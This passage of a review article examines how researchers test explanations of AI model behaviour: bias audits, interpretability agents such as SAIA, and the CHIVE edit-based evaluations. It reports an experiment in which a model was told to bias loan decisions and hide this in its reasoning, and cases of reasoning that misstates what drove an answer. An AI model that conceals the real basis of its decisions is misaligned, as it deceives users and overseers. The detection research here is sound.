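Strict thresholds miss many real effects. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that with 800 pairs, a fifth of which flip, and a threshold of 0.001, an effect must be 6.5 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Under the same conditions, a real effect of 3 points would pass only about 8% of the time, so a failed test is very weak evidence that a concept doesn't matter.

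The researchers ran the whole loan study five times on Gemma 3 12B. They found a gender bias in all five runs, biases for proficient English and formal tone in four, and a bias for minority ethnicity in only two. No run contradicted another, as one would expect from a real effect that is often too small to pass the test.

An effect that passes the test is likely to look larger than it is. With the same 800 pairs, an observed effect must be at least 5.2 points to reach the threshold, so any test that detects a true effect of 3 points will exaggerate it. The researchers describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because strict testing suppresses borderline detections. That is a good reason to think there are more than 52 biases, but not that the 52 are larger than reported.

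They also planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to approve or reject loans based on a particular attribute and to hide this in its reasoning. They detected 34 of 40 planted biases, always in the right direction, and missed the other six because the model that checks the reasoning misclassified the target as having cited the attribute. But the instructions were to "always approve" or "always reject", which should produce effects far larger than 3 points. The result therefore shows that the procedure works on strong biases, but not how many weak ones it misses.

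### One concept, several edits

The hiring results list gender six times because the language model proposed six versions of the concept, each with different editing instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4, four versions passed, with effects between 2.8 and 5.1 points. The researchers dropped the other two because Claude's reasoning mentioned gender. For Gemma 3 27B, one version passed, with an effect of 5.0 points, and the other five produced no significant result.

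Some of this disagreement may be noise. If one version passes with an effect of 5 points and another fails with an effect of 3, the two results are compatible. To claim that a model responds more to pronouns than to first names, a tester would have to compare the two effects directly, ideally on the same résumés.

The texts produced by one instruction also vary between runs. On the hiring task, Arcuschin and colleagues had the rewriter carry out each of nine editing instructions three times, with Gemma 3 12B set to give the same answer to the same input. The direction of each instruction's effect never changed, but the size sometimes did. One gender instruction gave effects of 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. An instruction about willingness to relocate, which was not among the reported biases, gave effects between 2.2 and 3.1 points.

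But different edits can also test different things. For race, the rewriter sometimes changed a name, such as "Brad" to "Jamal", and sometimes added membership of Alpha Phi Alpha, a historically Black fraternity. An employer could also learn about the candidate's activities and connections from the membership. For Spanish, one edit described a teacher as "Fluent in Spanish and experienced in bilingual education", which adds work experience as well as a language.

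The researchers repeated the Spanish edits with French, German and Mandarin to find out what the Spanish stood for. On 200 pairs per language, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in all four models, while French and German mostly had effects near zero. Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. They take this as a sign that the preference is partly ethnic or cultural, but Spanish may also be more useful to an American employer. None of these results were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

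*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that the choice of edit matters. The researchers asked three language models for medical, salary and legal advice in 14.8 million prompts, and signalled the user's race by a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or African American dialect. For eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two of these cues gave racial differences in opposite directions. A tester who used only one cue would have contradicted the majority of the cues in 32% of cases.

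One reason is that models often do not infer race from the cue. GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black in 99% of prompts with an explicit label, but in only 9% to 36% of prompts with a name, depending on the name list. A null result for names could therefore mean either that the model treats the groups equally or that it did not infer the user's race. Another reason is that the cues carry other information. Dialect changes the grammar of the whole request, and it produced the largest differences in a model that never identified the dialect's speakers as Black.

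It is therefore safest to state a verdict as the effect of a specific edit, such as "Changing Brad to Jamal raised the acceptance rate", which the test directly supports. A broader claim, such as "The model favours Black candidates", requires consistent results from several different edits. A tester should choose these edits before seeing any results and report each one, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend.

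### Refining a hypothesis after seeing the results

Trying several edits also makes a false pass more likely. If a tester tries up to six versions, starting with pronouns and then first names, and stops when one passes at the 5% level, the chance of a false pass is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. A tester who counts the attempts can correct for this.

Counting hypotheses is much harder when a language model sees the results and rewrites its hypothesis to fit them. Each new wording may fit a chance pattern in the data, and nobody can say how many other wordings the model would have written if those patterns had been different. Arcuschin and colleagues avoid this problem because o3 proposed its concepts without seeing any decisions. They suggest that later versions could refine concepts over several rounds, but the final test would then need new inputs, where the same chance patterns are unlikely to recur.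 Wang and colleagues ran their final test on unseen prompts for this reason.

Testers can also use new data to retest a hypothesis that narrowly missed the threshold. For example, they could test the one with *p* ≈ 0.0016 alone on 1,000 new pairs. The threshold would then be 0.05, and a similar result would pass easily. The pairs should come from new résumés, because new edits of the old ones would share the same peculiarities.

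Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how to keep this distinction when adding data. They tested whether applicants' names affect five language models in hiring, lending and medical triage, and fixed their main test before collecting any data. None of their 36 planned comparisons passed. One estimate, about how the models rank job candidates, was too imprecise to rule out an effect found in an earlier study. Before collecting 12,000 more ranked candidates, they decided how small an effect would have to be to count as ruled out. They reported the new result separately.

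### How large an effect matters

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose 100,000 pairs produce 5,150 flips one way and 4,850 the other. The statistic is 300²/10,000 = 9, and *p* is 0.0027, but the effect is only 0.3 percentage points.

Arcuschin and colleagues point out that an effect of 3 percentage points would change about 30 decisions in every 1,000 applications. That could matter a lot to a lender or a regulator, particularly if the attribute is religion. But other attributes had much larger effects in the hiring task, where living close to the job raised acceptance by 20 points and showing a willingness to learn raised it by 18. The researchers excluded these effects because the models cited them openly, so the list of 52 biases does not show which attributes most affect the models' decisions.

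Comparisons with people also need care. The researchers describe their effects as small next to a well-known experiment in which employers called back applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often. The 50% is a relative difference. An increase from 6% to 9%, for example, is 50% in relative terms but only 3 percentage points.

A tester can avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance on the smallest effect that matters. Vohra and Ravikiran chose 0.090 points on a five-point rating scale, the advantage for Black applicants in the earlier study. Their estimate for hiring was 0.047, and they could rule out anything above 0.084, so the advantage may be real but is probably smaller than the published one. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, they estimated a gap of −0.2 percentage points, with a range from −0.5 to 0.2. This makes a pooled effect of 3 percentage points very unlikely for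 their models, names and prompts, which differ from those of Arcuschin and colleagues.

The same check shows that two negative results can differ widely in the size of the effects they rule out. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of language models on descriptions of patients in pain, and none of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was significant after correction. The pain ratings could not have differed by more than one point on a scale from 0 to 10, but for decisions about opioids, their smaller first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

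## Can an agent that designs its own tests find the true cause?

In the tests so far, researchers decided beforehand which kinds of input to generate and how to compare them. An agent makes these decisions itself. It is a language model that can run code, so it can query the target model, look at the responses, revise its hypothesis and choose the next inputs. This lets it follow up a surprising result, but one model may then propose the claim, design the test and decide when to stop.

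### The first agents

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests such agents on over 2,000 small functions built with known rules. Some are formulas or string operations, and others simulate a neuron that responds to one subject, such as "plants and botany". The agent cannot see the rules and can only enter inputs and read the outputs.

In one run, the simulated neuron responded to road transport. GPT-4 tried "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. It then tried other vehicles. "Bus" and "motorcycle" scored above 0.9, while "boat" and "airplane" scored near zero. GPT-4 concluded that the neuron responds to ground transportation vehicles. This is close but too broad, and GPT-4 already had evidence against it, because "train" had scored only 0.13.

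GPT-4 was the best of the four language models in the study, and it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. To score a description, another model used it to pick the matching input from three options, so a useless description would score about 0.33. On the simulated neurons, GPT-4 scored 0.56, or 0.89 when it started with ten example inputs, two of them related to the subject. But it also scored 0.89 when it saw the outputs for those examples and ran no experiments.

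Experiments helped more on functions that look up facts, such as a country's capital. Agents scored 0.74 with examples alone, 0.78 with experiments alone, and 0.92 with both. Without examples, the agents tended to start with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids.

In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues extended the idea to images with MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent. It can look up the real images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, and edit existing ones. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts, with instructions to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

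### How SAIA works

The crosswalk claim came from SAIA, the Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent that Li and colleagues developed from MAIA. SAIA takes a target model and an object, such as a pedestrian, and looks for features that raise or lower the model's score while the object is present.

SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and writes Python code that combines several tools. It can get the target model's score for any image, find the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest scores, generate images, edit them, and ask for a summary of what several images have in common. One tool describes images without access to the current hypotheses, so the hypotheses cannot bias its descriptions.

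The agent lists hypotheses, tests them all, analyses the scores and updates the list. For a suit detector, it might change the suit's colour in one image and generate suits in different places. It continues until it has confirmed or rejected every hypothesis, then states a conclusion.

MAIA would stop there, but SAIA tests its conclusion further in a step Li and colleagues call self-evaluation. As in the crosswalk example, this uses ten generated images that should score high and ten that should score low. A separate language model writes their descriptions. If the two sets' average scores are too close, the agent receives the images with their descriptions and scores, along with ten real photographs that scored high.

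The agent's instructions for this stage attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist". They also tell it to group all the high-scoring images together, whichever set they came from. This makes sense because an image that scored high when it should have scored low can show what the conclusion missed.

SAIA then starts a new round of experiments. It usually needs two to four rounds and stops after at most ten. If no conclusion passes, it returns the one that best matched the target model's scores. A run of ten rounds costs about $3.

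In one run on a teddy bear detector, SAIA first concluded that the detector scored teddy bears higher in educational settings. But the highest-scoring test images showed a child interacting directly with the bear, not just educational settings in general. SAIA narrowed its hypothesis to "child interaction" and began testing again.

### Detectors with planted dependencies

To measure how often SAIA finds the right answer, Li and colleagues built 130 detectors with planted dependencies. Each combines two existing models. The first looks for the object and gives a score *O*(*x*). The second checks for the planted attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. If the object is missing, the detector returns a low random score. Otherwise its score is

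$$C(x)=\begin{cases}O(x) & \text{if the attribute is present}\\[2pt] (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if it is absent}\end{cases}$$

The strength α is almost certainly the share of the score that the detector loses. If a bird on a beach scores 0.8, the same bird elsewhere would score 0.08 with α = 0.9 and 0.4 with α = 0.5. This fits the main text's statement that higher values make the dependency stronger. It also fits an experiment in the appendix, where accuracy fell by less than five percentage points for values of α up to 0.3 and collapsed above 0.5. However, the main text also calls α a "multiplication factor", which would mean that α = 0.9 leaves 90% of the score. One line in the appendix describes α = 1 as "no discount", but this contradicts the other results and is probably a mistake.

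The 18 types of dependency cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the gender and age of people in the image, and states such as an open umbrella. About 30 of the detectors reverse a common association. For example, one responds more strongly to aprons when men wear them. These detectors help test whether an agent relies on evidence, because an agent that ran no experiments could wrongly guess that this one prefers aprons on women.

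For most attributes, the second model is SigLIP, which works much like CLIP. The detector therefore depends on what SigLIP classifies as a beach, so even the correct description will not predict every score. For age and gender, the second model is FairFace, which classifies faces. One of the teddy bear detectors responds to young people. If that was the detector in the example, "child interaction" was an improvement but still too narrow, because a child's face should be enough even if the child isn't playing with the bear.

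### Did self-evaluation help?

Li and colleagues scored each description by generating 20 images in the same way and counting how often the target model's response matched the prediction. If eight of the ten images expected to score high did so, and seven of the ten expected to score low did so, the description's predictiveness would be 15/20, or 75%.

With both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5, SAIA's average predictiveness rose over the rounds and approached that of the true descriptions. SAIA also beat three alternatives. One described only the images with the highest scores, as MILAN does. Another was a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model but no self-evaluation. The third ran ten of these agents and kept the most predictive description. The third comparison is the most informative because it shows that SAIA's advantage does not come only from having several attempts.

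However, SAIA uses almost the same measure as predictiveness to decide whether to keep revising, so its score would probably rise over the rounds even if its descriptions came no closer to the planted attribute. For a more independent check, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which of two descriptions was closer in meaning to the true one. With α = 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description over the alternatives between 59% and 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Self-evaluation seems to make the descriptions more accurate, but by much less than the rising curves suggest.

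The clearest improvement came from ten extra detectors with two planted attributes each. Five gave a full score only if both attributes were present, and the other five needed only one:

| Detectors | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes required | MAIA-style | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both attributes required | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Either attribute enough | MAIA-style | 0 | 2 | 3 |
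| Either attribute enough | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Self-evaluation helps when the detector requires both attributes. Suppose a bus detector scores high only for red buses in a city, and the agent has concluded only that it scores red buses higher. Some of the ten images the agent expects to score high will show red buses in the countryside, and their low scores will reveal that the conclusion is incomplete.

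When either of two attributes is enough to trigger a detector, a conclusion that names only one of them can still pass the test. Suppose a detector responds to wooden benches and to any bench on a beach, and the agent concludes "wooden benches". In a test with ten wooden benches and ten others, all the wooden ones will score high, and the others will score low unless they are on a beach. If one of them is, the conclusion still predicts 19 of the 20 scores correctly.

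Li and colleagues think SAIA did badly on these detectors because it stopped after finding one attribute. That can explain only one of its four failures, since in the other three it found neither attribute. They also describe a more worrying problem, in which SAIA finds something that accompanies the cause, as water accompanies hulls in the boat photos. For the bench detector, it settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", presumably because such benches are often wooden.

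### When the image generator makes mistakes

Li and colleagues also sabotaged SAIA's image generator to see whether the agent would notice. They replaced the description with an empty one in half of the agent's requests, so the generator drew something unrelated. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of these trials. It then ignored the bad images or found another way to run the experiment, such as editing a real photograph.

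This is encouraging, but an unrelated picture is about the easiest mistake to spot. An off-target change is much harder to notice if the requested feature is there and the picture looks normal.

A second experiment tested a subtler fault, gender bias in the image generator, using a tie detector with a planted preference for men. When SAIA asked for "a person", the researchers changed this to "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the dependency every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. If every person wearing a tie is a man, the scores stay high and don't show that gender matters. The unmodified generator has the same bias, since it almost always draws a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie".

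SAIA's instructions also helped it by listing gender among the biases to look for, along with setting, race, age, lighting and camera angle. An agent told to check for gender bias can explicitly request images of women. Finding a dependency that nobody thought to list would be a harder test.

### Teachers and crosswalks

Li and colleagues then applied SAIA to two models in which nobody had planted dependencies. For CLIP, they measured the similarity between an image and a text such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. For YOLOv8, besides the reliance on crosswalks, it reported that the detector responds more strongly to cyclists seen from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

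To support these claims, the researchers compared the average scores of generated images with and without each feature. They also selected real photographs with and without it:

| Object and claimed feature | Generated, with / without | Real, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, classroom (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist, laboratory (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Cyclist, viewing angle (YOLOv8) | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
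| Pedestrian, crosswalk (YOLOv8) | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Every difference goes in the predicted direction, so the claims do not depend entirely on quirks of generated images. The evidence from real photographs is weakest for CLIP's teachers, with a gap of 0.02, and for a claim about wine glasses, with a gap of 0.01. The table gives only averages, so it does not show whether these gaps exceed the usual variation between photographs.

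For YOLOv8, the gaps are much larger in the real photographs than in the generated images. The crosswalk gap rises from 0.21 to 0.42, and the cyclist gap from 0.03 to 0.15. Li and colleagues take the agreement between the two kinds of image as strong support. But the comparison using real photographs is correlational, because nobody added or removed the crosswalks. People at crosswalks may be closer to the camera, or less often hidden behind parked cars, which could account for part of the larger gap. Removing the crosswalks from the same photographs would test the claim more directly.

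It is also unclear whether the dependency on classrooms is a fault, since a photograph of an adult usually contains little else to show that the person is a teacher. Li and colleagues say that SAIA is meant to find dependencies, and they leave users to decide which ones are harmful.

### Can an agent check its own claim?

Self-evaluation is attractive because it can be used when the true cause is unknown. It checks whether a claim predicts the scores of new images, including some that should score low, and many false claims will fail. But passing shows only that the claim predicts the scores of the images in the test.

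Suppose a teddy bear detector gives bears a higher score only when a child is nearby, but the agent has concluded that it prefers educational settings. The generator puts a child in nine of the ten classrooms and in two of the ten other scenes. With α = 0.9, bears near a child score 0.8 and the others score 0.08. The classrooms then average 0.73 and the other scenes 0.22, and the agent's conclusion correctly predicts whether the score is high or low in 17 of the 20 pictures. An agent could easily stop there, and generating more pictures with the same imbalance would only seem to confirm the mistake.

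A better test would include scenes for which the two hypotheses make different predictions:

| Scene | "Educational settings" | "Children" |
|---|---|---|
| Classroom with a child | high | high |
| Classroom without a child | high | low |
| Living room with a child | low | high |
| Living room without a child | low | low |

The scenes in the two middle rows distinguish between the hypotheses. But the instructions for creating the test images mention only the agent's current hypothesis, so these scenes appear only by chance. The agent could instead name the most plausible alternative to its conclusion and request images for which the two predict different results.

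The agent might not think of the right rival explanation, though. According to the paper's main text, another copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the test descriptions, but according to the appendix, GPT-4o does. If Claude writes both the claim and the test, the two can share a mistake, as a rewriter and a judge can. For example, Claude might assume that every laboratory contains people in white coats. The agent would then attribute the effect of the coats to the laboratory, and the test descriptions would put coats in every laboratory. Using GPT-4o should help somewhat, but it may well make the same assumption.

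Li and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's existing beliefs may limit which hypotheses it considers and cause confirmation bias. They think this probably explains why SAIA did worse on the detectors with reversed associations, such as aprons on men. SAIA still improved on these detectors over the rounds, so the experiments overcame some of its expectations.

An agent that keeps revising its claim can also pass by luck. A useless claim, whose 20 predictions each have a 50% chance of being right, would pass a test with a pass mark of 15 about 2% of the time. An agent that tested ten such claims would have a 19% chance of at least one passing. It makes sense to test the final claim once more on new images, ideally with descriptions written by a model from another developer.

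### When experts supply the right answer

Planted dependencies give researchers an answer to check against, but they are simpler than most of what real models do. Researchers can also test whether an agent can reproduce published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found several problems. Three of the researchers had also worked on FIND and SAIA.

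Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. In one task, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the agent had to explain what each head contributes to that answer. It could write new prompts, see which words a head attends to, and replace a head's output with its output on another prompt. The researchers compared its explanations with published ones on six such tasks.

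The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component of the models. It did roughly as well as a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one go. Haklay and colleagues rightly point out that scoring only the final answer gives the agent no credit for good experiments, but the value of better experiments is unclear if they don't lead to better answers.

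Part of the difficulty is that the published answers can be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study had described one attention head as attending to the previous word, but on 150 ordinary texts, the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent would lose points for rejecting the published description, even if it was right to do so.

Claude also knew one of the answers beforehand. When the researchers asked about the "Mary and John" task without letting it run experiments, it listed the individual heads and their published roles. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly avoided the original terminology, so nobody would have noticed without asking. On other tasks, it could often guess a plausible explanation.

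Haklay and colleagues tested whether Claude was relying on memory by mixing its experimental results with scrambled ones. Claude's accuracy hardly changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. The noise would not have mattered if Claude had only been repeating the published answer, so the experiments must have contributed something. Its good performance with moderate noise could still come from memory or from a pattern that remained visible in the results.

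SAIA's benchmark avoids the problem of memorised findings because Li and colleagues built the detectors themselves, but a language model could still guess some of the answers. Given only the word "tie", it might propose that the detector prefers men, which is true of one of the planted detectors. The detectors with reversed associations guard against this, but none of the comparisons used a language model that guessed from the object's name alone. In the driving experiment with GIFT, such guesses never produced the planted bias, which made the later success much more convincing.

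Haklay and colleagues suggest an alternative that needs neither experts nor a language model's opinion. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers measured that change for every pair of heads, then checked whether the agent had grouped interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, its groupings for the "Mary and John" task scored 0.03 on average, compared with 0.21 for the experts' groupings and −0.28 for random ones. This method can detect a poor grouping but doesn't test whether the agent's description of a group is correct.

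### Texts written to break a hypothesis

An agent can also write inputs specifically to make its hypothesis fail. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built InterpAgent, which does this for hypotheses about features of language models. It writes 24 short texts to test each hypothesis, including some that should activate the feature, some that should not, edge cases and "adversarial" cases. The agent measures the activations, a language model criticises the hypothesis based on the failures, and the agent revises it.

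For one feature of Gemma 2, the first description was about technology and troubleshooting. The revised versions identified informal French as the main trigger, but all four still mentioned technology. A good adversarial text would be informal French about cooking. If it activated the feature as strongly as informal French about computers did, the agent could drop technology from the description.

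Marin-Llobet and Ferrando do not report separate results for the adversarial texts, so it is unclear how often those texts exposed a bad hypothesis. By default, the same language model proposes the hypotheses, writes the tests and criticises the results, so the adversarial texts can cover only the alternative explanations that the model generates.

The main result is also weaker than it looks. After up to four revisions, the agent ranked a revised hypothesis first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But with four revisions and one original, a random pick would be a revision 80% of the time. By this standard, Gemini's and Claude's revisions were about as good as their first attempts, and GPT-4o mini's were worse.

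The rankings also seem to depend a lot on the particular test texts. For the French feature, two revisions with almost the same meaning had very different results. For one, the texts that should activate the feature did so 2.53 standard deviations more strongly than the other texts. For the second, they activated it 0.72 standard deviations less strongly.

Only two of the seven measures behind the ranking compare activations directly. The other five rate how well the wording fits example texts. For another feature, "terms related to medical research and methodologies" ranked above a description about pharmacology and geometry, although activation differed by 0.99 standard deviations for the first and 8.54 for the second. A hypothesis can therefore rank higher because it reads well, even if another predicts the feature's activations far better.

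InterpAgent reported that that feature seemed to have several meanings, including code and equations as well as scientific writing.

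## Do confirmed explanations predict how a language model responds to new prompts?

An explanation of a language model's answer should help people predict what the model would do with a different prompt. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If the model then answers that penguins can't fly, its explanation misled the reader about the model.

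An explanation can be true about the world and still fail to predict a model's answers to new prompts. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions whose answers should follow from each explanation. A person or language model then used the explanation to predict the model's answers. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the predictions matched the model's real answers 77% to 84% of the time. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with the accuracy of the predictions made from it.

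These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly, so a simulator that knew the right answers would have predicted about 76% of those responses without the explanations. The explanations may therefore have added little.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) addresses this by having people and language models make predictions before and after they see the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also compare the two accuracies, and divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

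$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise a simulator's accuracy from 80% to 85%, this normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.05/0.20, or 25%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from existing datasets, such as two patients who differ in one or two characteristics. The models' explanations of their own answers raised the simulators' prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11% to 37%. But for 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

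### Investigating behaviour in real conversations

A patient record has a dozen or so characteristics, while a real prompt can run to hundreds of words, any of which might affect the model's response. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find and test explanations of how models respond to such prompts. The case of Gemma and the misleading parameter names came from CHIVE.

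CHIVE starts by sampling 30 responses from the target model to each prompt. The evaluation data came from 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour in a single response. The question stays fixed so that the investigator can't redefine the behaviour later to suit its explanation.

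Opus then investigates as an agent, much as SAIA does with image models. Opus runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and sampling a new batch of responses in each. Another model counts how often the behaviour occurs. Opus writes an explanation, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support it. For the evaluation data, the researchers averaged five ratings and kept investigations with an average of at least 8. Each investigation cost about $2.

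Karvonen and colleagues call the judge independent, but it is the same model as the investigator, Opus 4.6. It receives the full record of experiments, so it can catch an edit that changed more than the investigator claimed. However, it may well overlook the same alternative explanations as the investigator.

For Gemma's mistake about the range of randomNum, the investigation included these edits:

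| Edit | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The edits show that the error is common only when both parameter names suggest limits, and that the rest of the script has little effect on it. Opus concluded that the names mislead Gemma.

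### Why the researchers trust the edits more than the explanation

Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured effect of each edit as ground truth, but not the written explanation. They expect many explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes.

In the report on randomNum, Opus considered whether Gemma was avoiding criticism of the code to be helpful, and marked this hypothesis "refuted" because the error persisted when Gemma was asked to find bugs. But that request cut the error rate from 87% to 43%. It may have made Gemma more careful or more willing to criticise, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. The report also claims that the parameter names override Gemma's own reasoning. The renaming experiments show how the names affect the answer without showing what happens inside the model. Renaming the parameters nearly eliminates the error whether or not these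 interpretations are right.

Opus also writes its explanation after seeing the results, and the judge checks it against the same results. A good rating therefore shows that the explanation fits 5 to 15 experiments, much as a correlational score shows that a hypothesis fits existing data. Giving confirmed explanations to a simulator and having it predict the model's responses to edits that Opus had not tried could test whether they predict new responses. Karvonen and colleagues instead used the explanations as training data and built their evaluation from the edits.

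### Which edits count

From each investigation, the researchers select up to two edits that changed the behaviour and up to two that did not. They turn each into a claim that the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. The false claims are plausible because Opus chose to try those edits.

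Leaving out differences between 15 and 50 points makes wrong labels due to chance less likely. Suppose a behaviour occurs in half of all responses, with or without the edit. Two batches of 30 responses will almost never differ by 50 points, but they will differ by more than 15 points about a quarter of the time. Under the rule, those cases are left out instead of being labelled wrongly.

The rule also excludes many real effects. The request to find bugs reduced Gemma's error by 44 points, which falls between the thresholds for true and false. If a behaviour occurs in 40% of responses, an edit that eliminates it changes the rate by only 40 points, so a claim about that edit can't count as true either. Behaviours that occur in fewer than 30% of responses never reach the investigation stage. The method would therefore miss sabotage that affected one program in 200, even though a developer would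 urgently want to know why the model did it.

Three filters then remove claims that would make poor test questions:

- **Coherence.** A judge rates the proposed cause from 1 (a vague association) to 4 (a concrete mechanism), and the researchers keep claims rated 3 or 4. This excludes explanations such as "this combination of story elements makes the model choose this name".
- **Confounds.** A judge flags edits that changed more than one thing, either because Opus tested several factors together or because it altered a long prompt by accident. About 90% of claims pass.
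- **Reproducibility.** An agent carries out the edit again from a description of its intent, such as "change the athlete to a musician". About 90% of claims hold up. The others probably depended on the exact wording of the first edit.

For Gemma, the filters and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The coherence filter removed the most claims. This selection makes the evaluation fairer, but it also leaves claims that come from behaviour with unusually clear causes. The researchers say that more capable target models produced fewer such cases.

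### Do tools that read activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues first used the claims to evaluate interpretability tools, which are meant to show what happens inside a model. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools to read the target model's activations:

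- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of the activation at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists the features active at a token, each with a short description.

The predictor could not edit the prompt or change the activations, because running the edit would have revealed the answer. The table shows the AUC for Gemma, which here is the chance that a predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one:

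| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's clearly worse. There was also no improvement on a second target model, with more tool calls, or without the three filters. The researchers also had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise each tool's instructions and settings overnight, without success.

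In one case, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, and it always included *Phineas and Ferb*. Its visible reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. But the show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool that revealed the importance of list position would have been very useful here.

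The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, mostly because the descriptions made Opus more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. In one case, Gemma requested information about a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a seemingly unrelated setting, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. Opus had expected the request to continue after the change because the NLA described the generation of famous streamers' names.

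To find out why, the researchers examined the NLA's descriptions for 479 Gemma claims whose edits had changed the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but another model acting as a judge found an explicit causal link between them for only three claims (0.6%). When the judge checked every token instead of only those Opus had selected, the figure rose to 1.2%. Opus therefore had to infer causes from concepts that appeared near each other, which is the same problem as inferring that a boat classifier relies on water because water appears in the images.

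The 0.6% figure applies only to the NLA, and the researchers don't know whether the causal link is missing from the activations or the tools fail to extract it. Improved tools might do better. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) changes the training so that NLAs can combine activations from several layers and positions and make fewer false claims.

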